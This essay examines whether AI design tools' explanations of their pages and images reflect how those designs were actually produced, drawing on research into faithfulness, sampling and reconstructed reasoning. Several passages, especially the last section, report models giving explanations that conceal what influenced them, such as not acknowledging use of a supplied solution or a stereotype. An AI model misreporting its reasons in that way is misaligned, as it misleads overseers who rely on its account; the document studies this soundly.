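# Whether AI systems' explanations of their designs reflect how the designs were made

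## Design rationales, design critiques and what it means for one to be faithful

A design rationale is a text that gives reasons why a designed thing, such as a web page, poster or image, is the way it is. Human designers write rationales for clients and colleagues, and AI systems that generate designs now write them too. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried six popular tools that turn a plain-language request into a working website, including ChatGPT Canvas, Claude Artifacts and Lovable. All six followed the page with a description of it, ranging from one line to several. A reader can easily take such a description as an account of how the page was made. If it is one, it is *faithful*, a term from research on explaining AI models.

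Suppose a clinic asks one of these tools for a page where patients can book appointments. The tool builds the page and adds the sentence "I chose a blue header because it calms anxious patients." The clinic's request is the *brief* and the page is the *artefact*. The *generative process* is everything that produced the page: the model's internal computation, any other software the system used, and random sampling (a language model usually draws each next word by chance from a set of likely ones). The sentence about the header is a *post-hoc* rationale, because the tool wrote it after settling the colour. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses "post-hoc" in another sense, also common in the field, for methods that explain a model after it has been trained.

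### Four questions about one sentence

Someone at the clinic could ask four things about the tool's sentence:

- *Artefact consistency*: does the page have a blue header?
- *Design merit*: is calming patients a good reason to make a header blue?
- *Plausibility*: do people find the sentence convincing?
- *Faithfulness*: did a concern for calm produce the blue?

Opening the page settles artefact consistency. The check is worth making, since researchers have found gaps between what rationales describe and what tools build.

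Research on colour supports the sentence fairly well as a design reason. *Do we feel colours?* (Jonauskaite and Mohr, 2025), a review of 132 articles covering 42,266 participants, found that people associate blue, green and white with positive, low-arousal emotions. It leaves open whether these associations change what anyone feels in a particular setting. *Designing for calm* (Guerrier, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the clinic's, in which 30 patients awaiting cataract surgery sat in coloured room light for ten minutes per colour. Under blue light the patients rated their anxiety 2.87 points lower than under ordinary light, where the average was 5.6, and 24 of the 30 called blue calming. But blue did not differ significantly from green, purple or orange, and a room full of blue light is very different from a strip of colour at the top of a screen. Calm is therefore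 a reasonable justification for using blue, but a weak one for preferring it to green.

None of that bears on what happened inside the tool. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns that an explanation can give a correct argument for an answer without describing how the model reached it.

One tests plausibility by asking people. The clinic's manager would probably accept the sentence because it is short, mentions the patients, and fits what Jonauskaite and Mohr describe as a widely shared opinion that colours influence mood.

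Whether the rationale is faithful depends on why the model chose blue. The words "anxious patients" in the brief may have moved the model toward it. The blue could also have come from the clinic's logo, a chance draw, or a default the model uses regardless of the brief. A default is plausible because *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), a paper on making generative models' outputs more varied, reports that web pages generated by language models tend to converge on one look and structure.

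The four answers can come apart completely. In each row of this table, exactly one of them is yes.

| What happens at the clinic | Consistent? | Good reason? | Convincing? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool writes that blue saves printer ink. The header is blue by default, and nobody will print the page. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The tool writes that blue calms patients. The header is grey, and the manager is looking at it. | No | Yes | No | No |
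| The tool writes that trials show blue halves missed appointments. No such trials exist and the header is grey, but the manager reads only the message. | No | No | Yes | No |
| The tool writes that it picked blue because the clinic's name begins with B. That is true: another name would have led it to another colour. A stray line of code then turns the header grey. | No | No | No | Yes |

The example in the bottom row is a little strained, because it works only if we treat the choice of blue as separate from the page that patients see. But it shows that a faithful reason can be a silly one, and an overseer would still want to hear it.

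In a more ordinary case, the header is blue, calm is a defensible reason for it, and the manager is satisfied, but the tool would have used the same blue on a page for a car repair shop. The explanation then doesn't reflect how the tool chose the color, and the manager can't tell this by looking at the page.

Shin and colleagues show a real example with a different pattern. Models produced a minimalist web layout and justified it as a Japanese cultural preference, although Japanese web design favours pages dense with information. The description of the layout was accurate, and the justification could easily have sounded informed to someone who did not know Japanese websites, but it was a bad reason for the design. Shin and colleagues attribute the layout to a global default that overrode the regional preference. That is likely, but a mistaken belief about Japanese taste could have produced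 the same page. In that case, the justification would have been the actual reason for the design, even though it was factually wrong.

### What faithfulness means, and why it comes in degrees

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about models that process language, gives the usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model." For a design tool, the definition of faithfulness has to cover the whole generative process, since a random draw or a template can determine a colour without any reasoning.

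Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating whether an explanation sounds right from whether it is faithful. For example, training a text generator on explanations written by people makes its output sound right but does not guarantee that it is faithful. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people at their work does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn which answers to trust and would perform better, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

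The stakes depend on who acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. A manager who believes a design tool's unfaithful explanation for a blue header makes the same mistake as the judge, but the consequences are less serious.

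They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a process and loses information, so for some inputs it will deviate from what the model did. Every method therefore has counter-examples and would fail a strict standard. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A design tool might give reliable reasons for its colours but unreliable ones for its layouts. A single sentence can also be partly faithful. If the tool's default was already blue, and the mention of anxious patients only made it paler, then concern for calm explains how pale the blue is but not why the tool used blue.

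*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a definition that is easier to test, in which an explanation is faithful when it mentions a factor if and only if that factor influenced the decision. The "only if" is needed because, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, an explanation that repeated the whole input would never leave out a cause. A tool could likewise credit its header to the patients, the logo, the need for contrast and current fashion, and the list would be sure to include the right factor. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing evaluation methods do not suit explanations that language models give of their own outputs, but still encourages researchers to investigate whether those explanations are faithful.

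The wording of the clinic sentence adds a complication, because people use "I chose … because" to explain human actions. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) divide such explanations into a chain of causes and an attribution of intent. If "anxious patients" pushed the model toward blue only because most medical pages in its training data were blue, the causal part of the sentence is roughly right, since the header would have been another colour without those words. But a reader will also infer that the tool was trying to calm somebody, and it may have had no such intent. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations whose causal story is accurate and matches the intent that people will read into it. They also object to calling the words a model relied on a "rationale", because the term suggests a human motive.

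### Reasons written before and after the design

Siegel and colleagues separate two properties that researchers had been studying under one name. *Explanatory faithfulness* means that the text reflects the decision-making process. *Causal faithfulness* also requires the output to depend on the text. A text cannot affect what came before it, so the clinic tool's sentence, written after the page, cannot be causally faithful. It could still be explanatorily faithful if a concern for calm did lead to the choice of blue.

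Four of the six tools that Shin and colleagues tried (Gemini Canvas, Claude Artifacts, Lovable and Replit) also showed a plan before the page. If the clinic's tool had begun with the line "use a calm blue for anxious patients", the header could have depended on that line.

That would not be enough to make the reason true. The step that writes the code might respond only to the word "blue" in the plan. Changing "blue" to "green" would then turn the header green, but deleting "for anxious patients" would leave the page unchanged. The plan would control the header, but the reason in it would have no effect on the code. It would still be unclear whether calm had anything to do with the choice of blue in the plan.

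Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the properties separately. First, as models become more capable, they may do more tasks without written reasoning, which would make it hard to ensure that their output depends on what they write. Second, a model may use language differently from people, because meanings drift in training or because the text carries hidden information. Its output can then depend heavily on text that is misleading when read in the ordinary way.

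Something similar can happen in simpler systems. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg examined classifiers built in two parts, one that selects words from a passage and one that makes a decision using only those words. For one such system, which classified film reviews, they could predict the decision 69% of the time from the positions of the selected words alone, compared with 50% by chance. This means we can't assume the system relied on the meaning of the words, though it doesn't prove that the system used their positions.

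### How a critique differs from a rationale

A *design critique* is an assessment of an artefact's strengths and faults, usually with suggested changes. In *UICrit*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 3,059 critiques of 983 mobile app screens from seven professional designers, who wrote most of them and took the rest from a model's suggestions. They asked the designers to include in each critique the standard a good design would meet, how the screen falls short of it, and a way to fix that. For the clinic, a designer might write that patients with poor eyesight should be able to read the menu, but its pale grey letters are hard to make out against the blue and should be white.

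That critique is entirely about the page, and the critic could be completely right without knowing whether a person or a model made the page. The designers in the UICrit project also reviewed 5,927 comments by Gemini Pro Vision, an early multimodal model, and accepted only 776 as valid. They could judge each comment by comparing it with the screen.

A critic that did not help make the artefact can therefore still be useful. In *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models operated web pages they had not built, clicking controls and filling in forms, and reported the faults they found. The same coding agent then repaired the pages from each model's reports. The average score rose from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49, depending on which model wrote the report. The gains are modest and another language model awarded the scores, but no step required knowing how the pages were made.

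The same clause can appear in a design critique or a design rationale. "The blue header works because it calms anxious patients" is a critique, and a study of patients could support it. "I chose the blue header because it calms anxious patients" is a rationale, and the same study would not show whether it is faithful.

*CritiqueCrew* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes critique as a social practice that prompts designers to explain the reasoning behind their choices. In the paper's interviews, an engineer recalled a designer who proposed a non-standard font for a distinctive look. The engineer objected that it would break coding conventions and make the software harder to maintain. The objection is a critique, and the designer's case for the font is a rationale. The same four questions apply to this rationale as to the clinic tool's, since people also supply reasons after the fact.

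A critique becomes a claim about the design process when the critic explains why a fault arose. A reader can check whether a menu's letters are too pale by looking at the page, but checking whether they are too pale because the tool applied its stock theme without checking the contrast requires evidence about the tool, such as what happens to the letters when someone gives it a different theme.

Critics easily slip from describing a design to claiming what its designer intended, whether they are praising it or finding fault. *fCrit* (Nguyen and Vigliensoni, 2025) presents an AI critic for furniture design and demonstrates it on a bentwood armchair that the firm Gebrüder Thonet made around 1900. Readers can easily check the system's comments on the chair's continuous curves against a photograph, but the system then adds that the curves reveal "how intentionally unified the design is." A photograph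 can't show that the unity was intended, because wood bent in long pieces tends to form flowing lines whether or not the designer wanted them.

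## What the writer of a rationale can know about how a design was made

The writer of a rationale for an AI-generated design may have information beyond the finished design itself, depending on how the system made the design and which model writes the rationale.

### Removing noise from an image

Many image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start with pure noise and remove a little at each step, guided by the prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refining coarse structure into fine detail.

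Suppose the clinic orders a poster and it comes out blue. The prompt may have caused this, but so may the starting noise. In *Colorful-Noise*, Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026) took ten samples of starting noise for the image model SDXL and split each into broad, medium and fine patterns. They recombined these in all 1,000 possible ways and generated an image from each combination, using the same prompt. The images fell into groups mainly according to which sample had supplied the broad patterns, which largely set the overall structure and colour. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that the starting noise strongly influences colour palettes, whatever the prompt is about.

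A number called the seed determines the noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) examined 1,024 seeds across more than 22,000 prompts and found that, in the model Stable Diffusion 2.0, some seeds consistently gave greyscale images and others put borders around the picture. A rationale that explained the grey in such an image as a deliberately restrained palette would be wrong, because the grey came from a random number.

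A diffusion model of this kind outputs only an image, so another model has to write the rationale. That model usually receives the prompt and the finished image but not the starting noise, which would look like static anyway.

### Writing code token by token

A language model writes a web page's code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it reaches the header's background colour, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The system draws one, perhaps the beginning of a colour code for blue, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The finished code shows which tokens the system drew but not how likely each one was, so blue may have had a 95% chance or a 30% chance.

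The probabilities come from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The system keeps some of these, called keys and values, in memory, and the model uses them to compute later tokens. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the keys and values take up 136 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3-4B, a small open model.

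If the model then writes "I chose a blue header because it calms anxious patients", it can draw on the brief, the code and these stored numbers, but it has no list of which words in the brief made blue more likely.

### Prompting an image model

In many products, a user's request goes through a language model before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a page of documentation for developers, gives an example in which the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The language model rewrites the request, adding that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm and heartwarming. The rewritten prompt at least partly explains why the picture looks so cosy.

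Most users never see the rewritten prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, report that developers can retrieve rewritten prompts, but the ordinary web interfaces don't display them. To test whether rewriting affects the images, they gave original and rewritten prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India to two image models that do no rewriting of their own. They concluded that the rewriting itself caused cultural stereotyping in the images. Developers can turn rewriting off in some systems, but according to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), the language model is always active in others, such as GPT-Image-2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

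The language model in such a pipeline can have access to the brief, the prompt it wrote and the resulting picture. If its prompt specified a blue poster, it can correctly report that. If the prompt didn't mention colour, the language model has to guess why the poster is blue, because it can't access the noise and activations in the image model that produced the picture.

Some pipelines keep a fuller record. *Editable Visual Design* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design agent that runs on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent first has an image model, GPT Image 2, draw what the finished design could look like. It then takes colours and composition from that picture, writes the page as code, and repairs faults it finds in screenshots. A log called Agent Design Replay stores the output of every step.

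For the clinic, such a log might show that the header's blue came from the imagined picture, and that the prompt for the picture mentioned neither colour nor calm. That would be good evidence against the rationale about anxious patients. But Ye and colleagues overstate when they write that the log captures the agent's "full decision process", because it records what passed between the models but not why the image model made the picture blue.

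### Who writes the rationale

If the model that made the design writes the rationale in the same conversation, it has access to the stored activations and any plans, prompts and discarded drafts the conversation still contains.

The system could also make a new call to the same model and give it only the brief and the finished page. The model would have the same general tendencies, because they are part of its weights (the numbers fixed in training), but it would not have the plans and drafts.

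A model can rebuild its activations after they are gone. Qasim and colleagues removed the stored keys and values from six small models and recomputed them from scratch. The output was identical when the models always picked the most probable token. A fresh call that receives exactly the same text, including any hidden plan, should therefore arrive at the same activations, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The fresh call is at a disadvantage when some of the text is missing, or when it gets a screenshot instead of the code.

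A separate critic is a different model that took no part in making the design. Even with a complete transcript, it could not reproduce the generator's activations, because its weights are different.

| What the writer could use | Same model, same context | Same model, fresh call | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and artefact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans, prompts and drafts | Yes, while they remain in the context | Only if someone supplies them | Only if someone supplies them |
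| The language model's activations | Yes | Only by recomputing them from identical text | No |
| A separate image model's noise and activations | No | No | No |
| The generator's general habits | In its weights, though it may describe them badly | In its weights, though it may describe them badly | Only from studying its other designs |

A model may be able to explain itself better than an outsider could. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this idea the "privileged access hypothesis" and reports evidence on both sides. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which an outside model could infer how random another model's word choices had been just as well as the model that wrote the text. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained for the task explained their own computations better than other models did, including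 more capable ones.

### The limit on a writer who has only the brief and the artefact

Information theory makes the critic's position precise. Write B for the brief, Z for the generative process in one particular run, D for the artefact and R for the rationale. Let H stand for uncertainty, measured in bits. Then

I(Z;R|B,D) = H(Z|B,D) − H(Z|B,D,R)

is the amount by which reading the rationale reduces uncertainty about the process, for someone who already has the brief and the artefact. If the writer works from B and D alone, this amount is zero:

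I(Z;R|B,D) = 0

Two runs could have the same brief and the same finished page but different histories. The critic would receive the same material both times, so nothing in its rationale can depend on which history took place. The wording may differ, since the critic may also involve random draws, but those draws are unrelated to how the page was made. The critic can still point out something already in the page that a reader overlooked.

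How much this rules out depends on how much the brief and artefact reveal about how the design was made. The code of a page may include the name of the template it came from. A picture can also contain a clear trace of the seed that set its starting noise. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, a classifier was more than 99.9% accurate at identifying which of 1,024 seeds had produced an image. But knowing the seed isn't enough to tell whether the seed or the prompt made a poster blue.

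With generated code the trace can be even more complete. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) proves that a model's stored keys and values depend only on its weights and the tokens so far, so anyone who had the weights and every token of a run could compute them. No critic could do that by reading the page, but in information theory anything that can be computed from B and D counts as already revealed, however hard the computation. So when the brief and the code are the entire text of a run, the equation doesn't rule out recovering the activations. By the same equation, nobody can recover anything that left no mark on the brief or the code, such as a plan that the tool wrote and then deleted.

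A critic may also know what the generator usually does. For example, it may have learned from looking at a thousand of the generator's pages that most headers are blue. This can make its rationales right more often. But the critic has the same knowledge for every run, so it still can't tell apart two runs that ended in the same page.

### One blue header, two possible causes

Suppose the clinic's brief asks for a "calm" page. The tool first writes a short plan, which it deletes before the user sees anything. In some runs, the plan is to load a stock template with a blue header. In others, the plan is to skip the template and use blue because it suits the word "calm"; without that word, the tool would have used the green of the clinic's logo. Both plans produce identical pages. Among runs with this brief that produce a blue header, the blue comes from the template in 80% and from the word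 "calm" in 20%.

A critic that always writes "the header is blue for calm" is right in 20% of these runs, while one that knows the tool's habits and always writes "blue is the template's default" is right in 80%. No writer with only the brief and the page can expect to do better than that. If the critic instead named the template in a random 80% of rationales and calm in the rest, it would be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

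The critic could also write that blue was probably the template's default, with about a one in five chance that it came from the word "calm". That is accurate, and useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the tool. But it is equally accurate for every one of these runs, so a reader who already knows the odds still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the cause in a particular run after reading it.

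Someone can settle the matter for one run by deleting "calm" from the brief and running the tool again with the same random seed, so that it repeats the same chance draws. The header will stay blue if the color came from the template and turn green if it came from the word. Nobody can tell which from the original page alone, because it looks the same in both cases.

*Pixel is All You Need* made this kind of comparison on real systems, switching prompt rewriting on and off while keeping the canvas, prompt, seed and model the same. The clinic example is simpler than many real cases because it assumes that deleting a word doesn't affect the random draw that decides whether to load the template. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different outputs, and different explanations, even for identical input.

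If the tool writes the rationale itself, with the plan still in its context, the best possible score rises from 80% to 100%, because the plan mentions the template whenever the tool used it. But the tool could still write "for calm" every time because that sounds like a good reason, and it would then be right in only 20% of runs, the same as the critic that always says so.

A rationale can carry information about the run and still be false. A tool might write "for calm" whenever it had used the template, and "template default" whenever it had responded to the word "calm". Anyone who noticed the pattern could work out the true cause every time, even though every rationale would be false.

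### Is a self-explanation just more text?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model cannot explain its own output, even in the same context. Producing an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model." The model predicts one token after another, as it did for the original output, without examining how it produced that output. A genuine explanation of the process would refer to the training data, parameters or activations involved. If the model has no access to these, Sarkar reasons, its explanation cannot reflect them.

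Sarkar thinks that requesting the output and the explanation in one prompt may change the output, and may even improve it, but the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the thing they seem to explain, and thinks they can help people reflect on an output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats the argument about access as its first reason for doubting that self-explanations are faithful.

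We can't judge whether an explanation is accurate just from knowing that token prediction produced it. Token prediction can produce an accurate quotation from the brief, because the brief is in the context and influences the prediction. A rationale could be accurate in the same way if whatever made the header blue also influenced the words of the rationale.

The argument therefore depends on its "if", to which there is a strong objection. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer computes each word of its rationale using keys and values it computed when it wrote the header, so some information about the process is available to it. The second "execution" continues from the state the first left. If the tool deleted its plan but kept the activations for the code that followed, those activations might still hold traces of the plan.

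I think this reply refutes the claim that a faithful self-explanation is impossible, at least when the model wrote the design itself. But even though the stored activations are available, the model may not use them in its report. It could write "for calm" because the brief asks for a calm page, as any outsider might.

Experiments suggest that a model's reports about itself can sometimes depend on stored activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 draws on earlier activations when judging whether it had meant a previous reply, but calls such abilities "highly unreliable". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a model that could detect a concept planted only in its stored activations, but by default denied that anything was there. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more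 sceptical. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they show that simple classifiers with access only to the input could match some apparent feats of introspection. Without a test of the particular rationale, it is safer to treat "I chose blue for calm" as something an outsider could have written.

The reply also doesn't apply when a separate model makes the image. If a language model sends a prompt that doesn't mention colour and gets back a blue poster, it has stored activations for the prompt and perhaps for the poster. It has none from the steps that turned noise into the poster, so Sarkar's argument holds on that point.

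## Models trained on reasons reconstructed from finished designs

Models need examples to learn to write explanations like "I chose blue for calm", but designers leave few records of their reasoning. A design file records the colours, fonts and positions in the finished work, but seldom the reasons for them. Someone training a model to plan designs may therefore have thousands of designs but no plans to go with them. One solution is to have another model write the plans from the finished designs.

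### Plans for posters that already existed

*DesignAsCode* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a system that turns a one-sentence brief into a design, such as a poster or menu, written as web code. Its first component, the planner, writes several paragraphs of design reasoning, called a "layout_thought", then groups the elements, describes each image and specifies the text. A second component, the composer, writes the code.

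To train the planner, the researchers took about 10,000 designs from Crello, a public dataset that stores each design as separate layers. They gave each finished image to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to guess the short request behind the design. They then gave GPT-4o the layers as well and asked for a layout_thought, in a tone "as if you were planning the layout of this picture rather than explaining". Another OpenAI model, o3, described the image layers, and the text settings came directly from the design files. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to produce the whole plan from the guessed request alone.

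This data contains none of the designers' reasoning, and even the briefs are guesses. Like an outside critic, GPT-4o has the finished design but nothing from the work that led to it. The layers give it more information than a flat picture would, such as which shape lies on top of which. But Liu and colleagues told it to plan the layers strictly in stacking order, whereas a designer may well have started with the headline and chosen the background last.

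One training example is a poster for a mountain biking championship. Its layout_thought calls for a solid black background "to create a sleek and professional foundation". The designer may have chosen black for that reason, or may have started from a black template. GPT-4o could not determine which, and the planner is trained on the same confident sentence either way.

The reconstruction may also have described the poster incorrectly. According to the layout_thought, an orange stripe tilts in the opposite direction to a blue one for "balance and vibrancy", but in o3's descriptions both stripes run from upper left to lower right. Unless the design file rotates one of them, GPT-4o gave a reason for a difference in tilt that the poster doesn't have.

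The training still taught the planner something useful. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, the average layout score from a model judge fell from 63.67 to 52.78 out of 100. But because they replaced the entire planner, we can't tell from this comparison how much the layout_thought contributed, let alone the reasons in it.

### Reasoning with the answer already visible

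*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this procedure. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before answering. In the reverse procedure, a model receives a question and a good answer and writes reasoning that could connect them. As in design, the procedure is used because good answers are plentiful but the reasoning behind them is rarely written down.

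Write Q for the question, A for the answer and R for the reasoning. For a design tool, Q is the brief and A is the finished design. The training texts come from the distribution

P(R | Q, A)

which gives the probability of each possible piece of reasoning when the writer has both the question and the answer. Once trained, the model has only the question, so it has to write from

P(R | Q)

Reasons reconstructed from a finished design can be very different from the reasoning that produced it. For example, a writer explaining a finished black poster has no need to consider whether it should be white. A model trained on such explanations may pick up a style that Peng and colleagues call "linear, confident, and non-exploratory", which works badly when the model has to find the answer itself.

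They call the influence of the visible answer *anchoring* and measure it in three ways.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's words that turn up in the reasoning:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_A(w)

The sums run over the content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question. n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the numbers of times w occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight.

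*Trajectory anchoring* is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the reasoning:

A_traj = (1/|R|) Σ_t [ H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far) ]

H again stands for uncertainty, here about the token at position t, and |R| is the number of tokens in the reasoning.

*Probabilistic anchoring* goes in the other direction and measures how much easier the answer is to predict for someone who has read the reasoning:

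A_prob = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ]

Here ℓ is the average base-2 log-probability of the answer's tokens. Peng and colleagues set any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

Suppose the question is what colour a clinic's header should be, the answer is "blue", and the reasoning is "Make the header blue", with each word counting as one token. Seeing the answer doesn't change how well a model predicts the first three words. For the fourth, a model without the answer gives blue, green, white and grey a 25% chance each, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A model with the answer gives blue a 100% chance, which is 0 bits. Trajectory anchoring is the average difference per token, (0 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 0.5 bits.

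Now suppose someone tells the model not to name the colour, and it writes "Make the header cool". The model was certain to write "cool" given the answer, but without it "cool", "warm", "pale" and "dark" would have been equally likely. Someone who reads the sentence thinks blue and green are equally likely, so the answer's surprise falls from 2 bits to 1.

| Reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
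|---|---|---|---|
| "Make the header blue" | 1 | 0.5 bits | 1 |
| "Make the header cool" | 0 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 |

The answer has vanished from the wording, but it determined the last word just as completely as before.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

In their experiments, Peng and colleagues took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had the large model Qwen3-Max write polished answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote the reasoning for those answers. The researchers scored 5,000 pieces of reasoning per method and estimated trajectory anchoring from five points in each piece.

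Trajectory anchoring, multiplied by 100, was 2.3 when the model reasoned without the answer and 31.5 when it had the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end raised the figure to 34.7, and so did a harsher version of the instruction that included threats. But copying of answer words fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a 100-point scale, so anyone who checked only the wording would have concluded that the instruction had helped.

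Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away. They did not test this mechanism, and they leave the internal measurements that could confirm it to future work.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the increase itself. On a 100-point scale, the score rose from 47.5 to 52.5 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking but only from 49.6 to 50.8 in Qwen3-8B. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, which seemed to show the same effect, but the effect mostly disappeared with a more careful baseline. Peng and colleagues had good reason to replace that measure, since it tracked the length of the reasoning and never compared predictions with and without the answer. Still, a result that has already failed on one measure needs replication.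 The gap between 2.3 and 31.5 is much stronger evidence that a visible answer shapes the reasoning.

Their own remedy is to have the model write a skeleton first. The skeleton lists abstract steps with labels such as "plan", "inference" and "evaluation", each with a short note that describes an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this outline. Trajectory anchoring drops to 22.8, even though the answer stays visible throughout. In a stronger version, they first trained a large model to write in this format and used its output as training data.

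The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training on each kind of reasoning. ArenaHard uses open-ended requests, MultiChallenge uses long conversations, and AIME 2025 uses competition mathematics problems.

| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not reported | not reported | 70.0 |
| Answer visible | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
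| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, from a specially trained model | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The skeletons helped on every test. In mathematics, however, ordinary reconstructed reasoning cut the model's score by more than half, and the best version recovered less than a third of the loss. Some of that loss probably occurred because the training questions contained little mathematics at that level. Skeletons also don't make reasoning faithful, since 22.8 is still about ten times the figure for reasoning without the answer.

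This evidence comes from general chat questions, so applying it to design is an inference. The procedure is broadly the same, because GPT-4o wrote each layout_thought with the finished poster in its input and Qwen3-8B has to write one without it. The harm may be smaller for posters, because a brief has no single right answer and Peng and colleagues found less harm on open-ended tasks. But the texts probably depend heavily on the finished design, since Liu and colleagues asked for the position, size and colour of every layer. They also asked for a planning tone, which changed how the text sounds, but GPT-4o still had the poster in its input. They did not measure anchoring, so its size in these texts is unknown.

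### Where the text came from and what it does

A planner trained on invented reasons can still write reasons that affect the design. When someone uses DesignAsCode, the planner writes the layout_thought before any poster exists, then writes the rest of the plan and passes everything to the composer. If the layout_thought specifies a black background, the poster may turn out black because of that sentence, even though the planner learned to write such sentences from GPT-4o's guesses about other people's posters.

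A model trained on records of real design reasoning can also produce explanations that played no part in its designs. Suppose a company recorded designers thinking aloud and trained a model on the transcripts. If its tool wrote a rationale only after finishing each page, the rationale could not have affected the page. Knowing where the training texts came from is therefore not enough to tell whether a new explanation influenced the design. Even when the tool writes its reasoning first, an experiment on the working tool is needed to find out whether that reasoning governs the output.

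A written reason can only influence the words that come after it. In "solid black to create a sleek and professional foundation", the colour comes before its reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice of "black". But the same layout_thought opens with general aims, such as emphasising the "action and energy" of the event, and if a planner writes those first, they could affect every layer.

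### Rewarding explanations that people like

After training a model on examples, developers usually use *preference training*. People, or a model in their place, compare responses, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Often a *reward model* learns to predict these preferences and scores new responses.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that the reward model receives only the text of a response, so it can't check an explanation against the computation behind it. Human raters have the same problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

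Ferreira and colleagues tested the consequences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They gave it algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. It was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the right solution in the book than with an unrelated one, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points. They then generated 16 responses per problem and used a reward model to pick the best. Compared with a single response, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share acknowledging use of the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The advantage from having the right solution shrank slightly, so this isn't evidence of more copying, but the reward model didn't favor the few responses that acknowledged using the book.

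A second task gives clearer evidence. The model had to fill in a pronoun in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on gender stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the stereotyped answer only when the sentence named the profession, and the explanation didn't acknowledge the profession's influence. The rate of unfaithful explanations was 13.7% before preference training. It rose to 20.8% after training on one reward model's choices, but was practically unchanged, at 13.2%, with another reward model. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, depending on what the reward model favours.

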